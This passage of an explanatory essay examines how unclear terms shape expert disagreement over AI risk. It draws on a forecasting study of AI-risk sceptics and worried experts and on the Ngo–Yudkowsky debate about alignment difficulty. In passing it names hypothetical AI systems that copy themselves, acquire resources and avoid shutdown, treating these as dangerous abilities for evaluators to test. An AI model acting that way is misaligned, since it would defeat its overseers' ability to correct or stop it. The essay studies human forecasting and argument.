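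Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, since both could summarise the other side's arguments well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that extinctions often followed when a more intelligent species, such as humans, arrived somewhere new, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Better definitions of "catastrophe" would not change these differences.

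One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

This figure is easy to misread because it is an average over both possible answers. Suppose a worried participant's forecast is 25 per cent and a sceptic's is 1 per cent, and both think there is a 20 per cent chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If the testers find them, the forecasts rise to 45 and 5 per cent, a gap of 40 points. If they don't, the forecasts fall to 20 and 0 per cent, a gap of 20 points. The average gap is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24 points, the same as the original gap.

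Other numbers would give the same result. If both people's forecasts are consistent and they agree on how likely the finding is, no crux can reduce the gap between them on average. The gap can shrink on average only if they also disagree about the next few years, and in the 2022 tournament experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future. A figure of 5 per cent is therefore compatible with people changing their minds a lot once the answer is known. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, and the worried participants would be less worried if none had appeared by 2030.

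Changing the question narrowed the gap between the groups far more than finding cruxes did. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance and the median worried participant gave 40 per cent. Most of the agreement probably comes from the longer period. When Rosenberg and colleagues kept the end date of 2100 but asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the sceptics said 1 per cent and the worried participants said 32 per cent. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried participants and 2450 for the sceptics.

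So two people from these groups could both say that AI poses a serious threat to humanity and not notice that they disagree about when until one of them asks.

The label "sceptic" also hid some agreement. One sceptic called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk". Another participant wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance. People arguing over whose forecast is right could miss that they support the same policy.

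Even the carefully written crux questions left room for interpretation. In a comment on a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a reader asked what one condition required. It could require a system to start new copies of itself when someone deactivates one, or to do something much harder, which is to break into secure private computers and spread across them.

We can't tell from the study how much the shared definition helped, because no second group argued without one. The 22 participants were also unusual. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly and could argue well, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the worried ones. If people had disagreed only because they meant different things by "catastrophe", the definition might have ended their dispute quickly.

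### Ngo and Yudkowsky

Rosenberg and colleagues mostly reported people's forecasts, while a transcript lets readers see a misunderstanding as it happens. In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned about advanced AI, began a long debate in an online chat that MIRI had set up. They started with how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky described it as "really actually quite extremely difficult".

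In the first few messages of their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky dealt with a possible misunderstanding and a real disagreement. Yudkowsky began by saying he thought Ngo considered him wrong about both recursive self-improvement and consequentialism "in a related way". Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI could improve itself and then use its greater ability to improve itself further. "Consequentialism" here means choosing actions for their expected results, though moral philosophers use the word for a theory of right and wrong. Ngo answered "Right" and started to explain his objection.

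Ngo also wanted to know what Yudkowsky meant by "utility functions". A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. Saying that an AI has a utility function could mean that it stores such numbers somewhere, or only that its choices fit such a ranking. The two meanings of "goal-directedness" differ in a similar way. A critic needs to know which claim is being made before looking for evidence against it, so the ambiguity hindered criticism. But Ngo thought the question was probably secondary.

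On the main topic, Ngo had just confirmed that Yudkowsky understood his position, and they still disagreed. According to a reader's summary in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky considered recursive self-improvement and consequentialism useful abstractions that apply to the real world, whereas Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. Similarly, two engineers may define a frictionless surface the same way and still disagree about whether an icy road is close enough to one for the calculation to work.

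*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which Ngo wrote after these conversations, starts from the observation that AI has met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with systems much less general than people had expected to need. This is an argument about what has happened in AI research, and Yudkowsky could dispute it without either of them redefining a word.

The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky had safeguards that most arguments lack. Nate Soares moderated it, and he and Ngo wrote running summaries so that others could reply to them. One participant asked readers to report what he had said, not what they inferred he believed, because such inferences were often wrong. Rohin Shah also summarised the debate for the group and, according to *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), revised his summary before publishing it in his newsletter.

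A debate between two people this careful doesn't show how often unclear words hinder ordinary arguments. No one recorded their forecasts before and after the debate, so we don't know whether clarifying a term changed either person's view. Hidden disagreements are also hard to find in a transcript, because neither side asks about a word that both use confidently.

### What clarity can do to a dispute

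Once people agree on what a word means, their dispute may disappear, it may continue, or they may discover a new one. The table illustrates these outcomes with two invented researchers, Ana and Ben, who both predict when AGI will arrive.

| What happens | Their forecasts for "AGI" | Using a weak definition | Using a strong definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dispute disappears | Ana says 2028 and Ben says 2032 | Both say 2028 | Both say 2032 |
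| A dispute comes to light | Both say 2032 | Ana says 2032 and Ben says 2028 | Ana says 2040 and Ben says 2032 |
| The dispute carries on | Ana says 2028 and Ben says 2040 | Ana says 2027 and Ben says 2035 | Ana says 2028 and Ben says 2040 |

In the first two rows, Ana has the weak definition in mind and Ben has the strong one. In the last row, both already mean the strong one.

The argument over whether the CoinRun network showed an "inner alignment" failure belongs in the first row, because both sides could accept the same description of what the network did. Field's respondents may belong in the second, if some who agreed about "catastrophic risks" were thinking of rogue AI and others of inequality. The sceptics and worried participants, who nearly agreed about the next thousand years but disagreed sharply about this century, may belong there too. Their dispute about this century belongs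 in the last row, along with Ngo and Yudkowsky's over whether certain abstractions fit the real world.

These examples don't show which outcome is most common, and they probably make stubborn disputes look more common than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who had already failed to persuade each other. MIRI set up a long debate between two people known to disagree. If Ana and Ben had cleared up their disagreement in two emails, nobody would have organised a study or published the emails.

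Ana and Ben could each make a forecast under both definitions to find out which row they are in. They should do this even if their original forecasts match, and the experiment with finches and penguins suggests that they are least likely to think of it then. It would take a few minutes, whereas the median sceptic spent 80 hours looking for cruxes. The method works less well if one of them thinks the other's definition already assumes the answer, as "dephlogisticated air" did.
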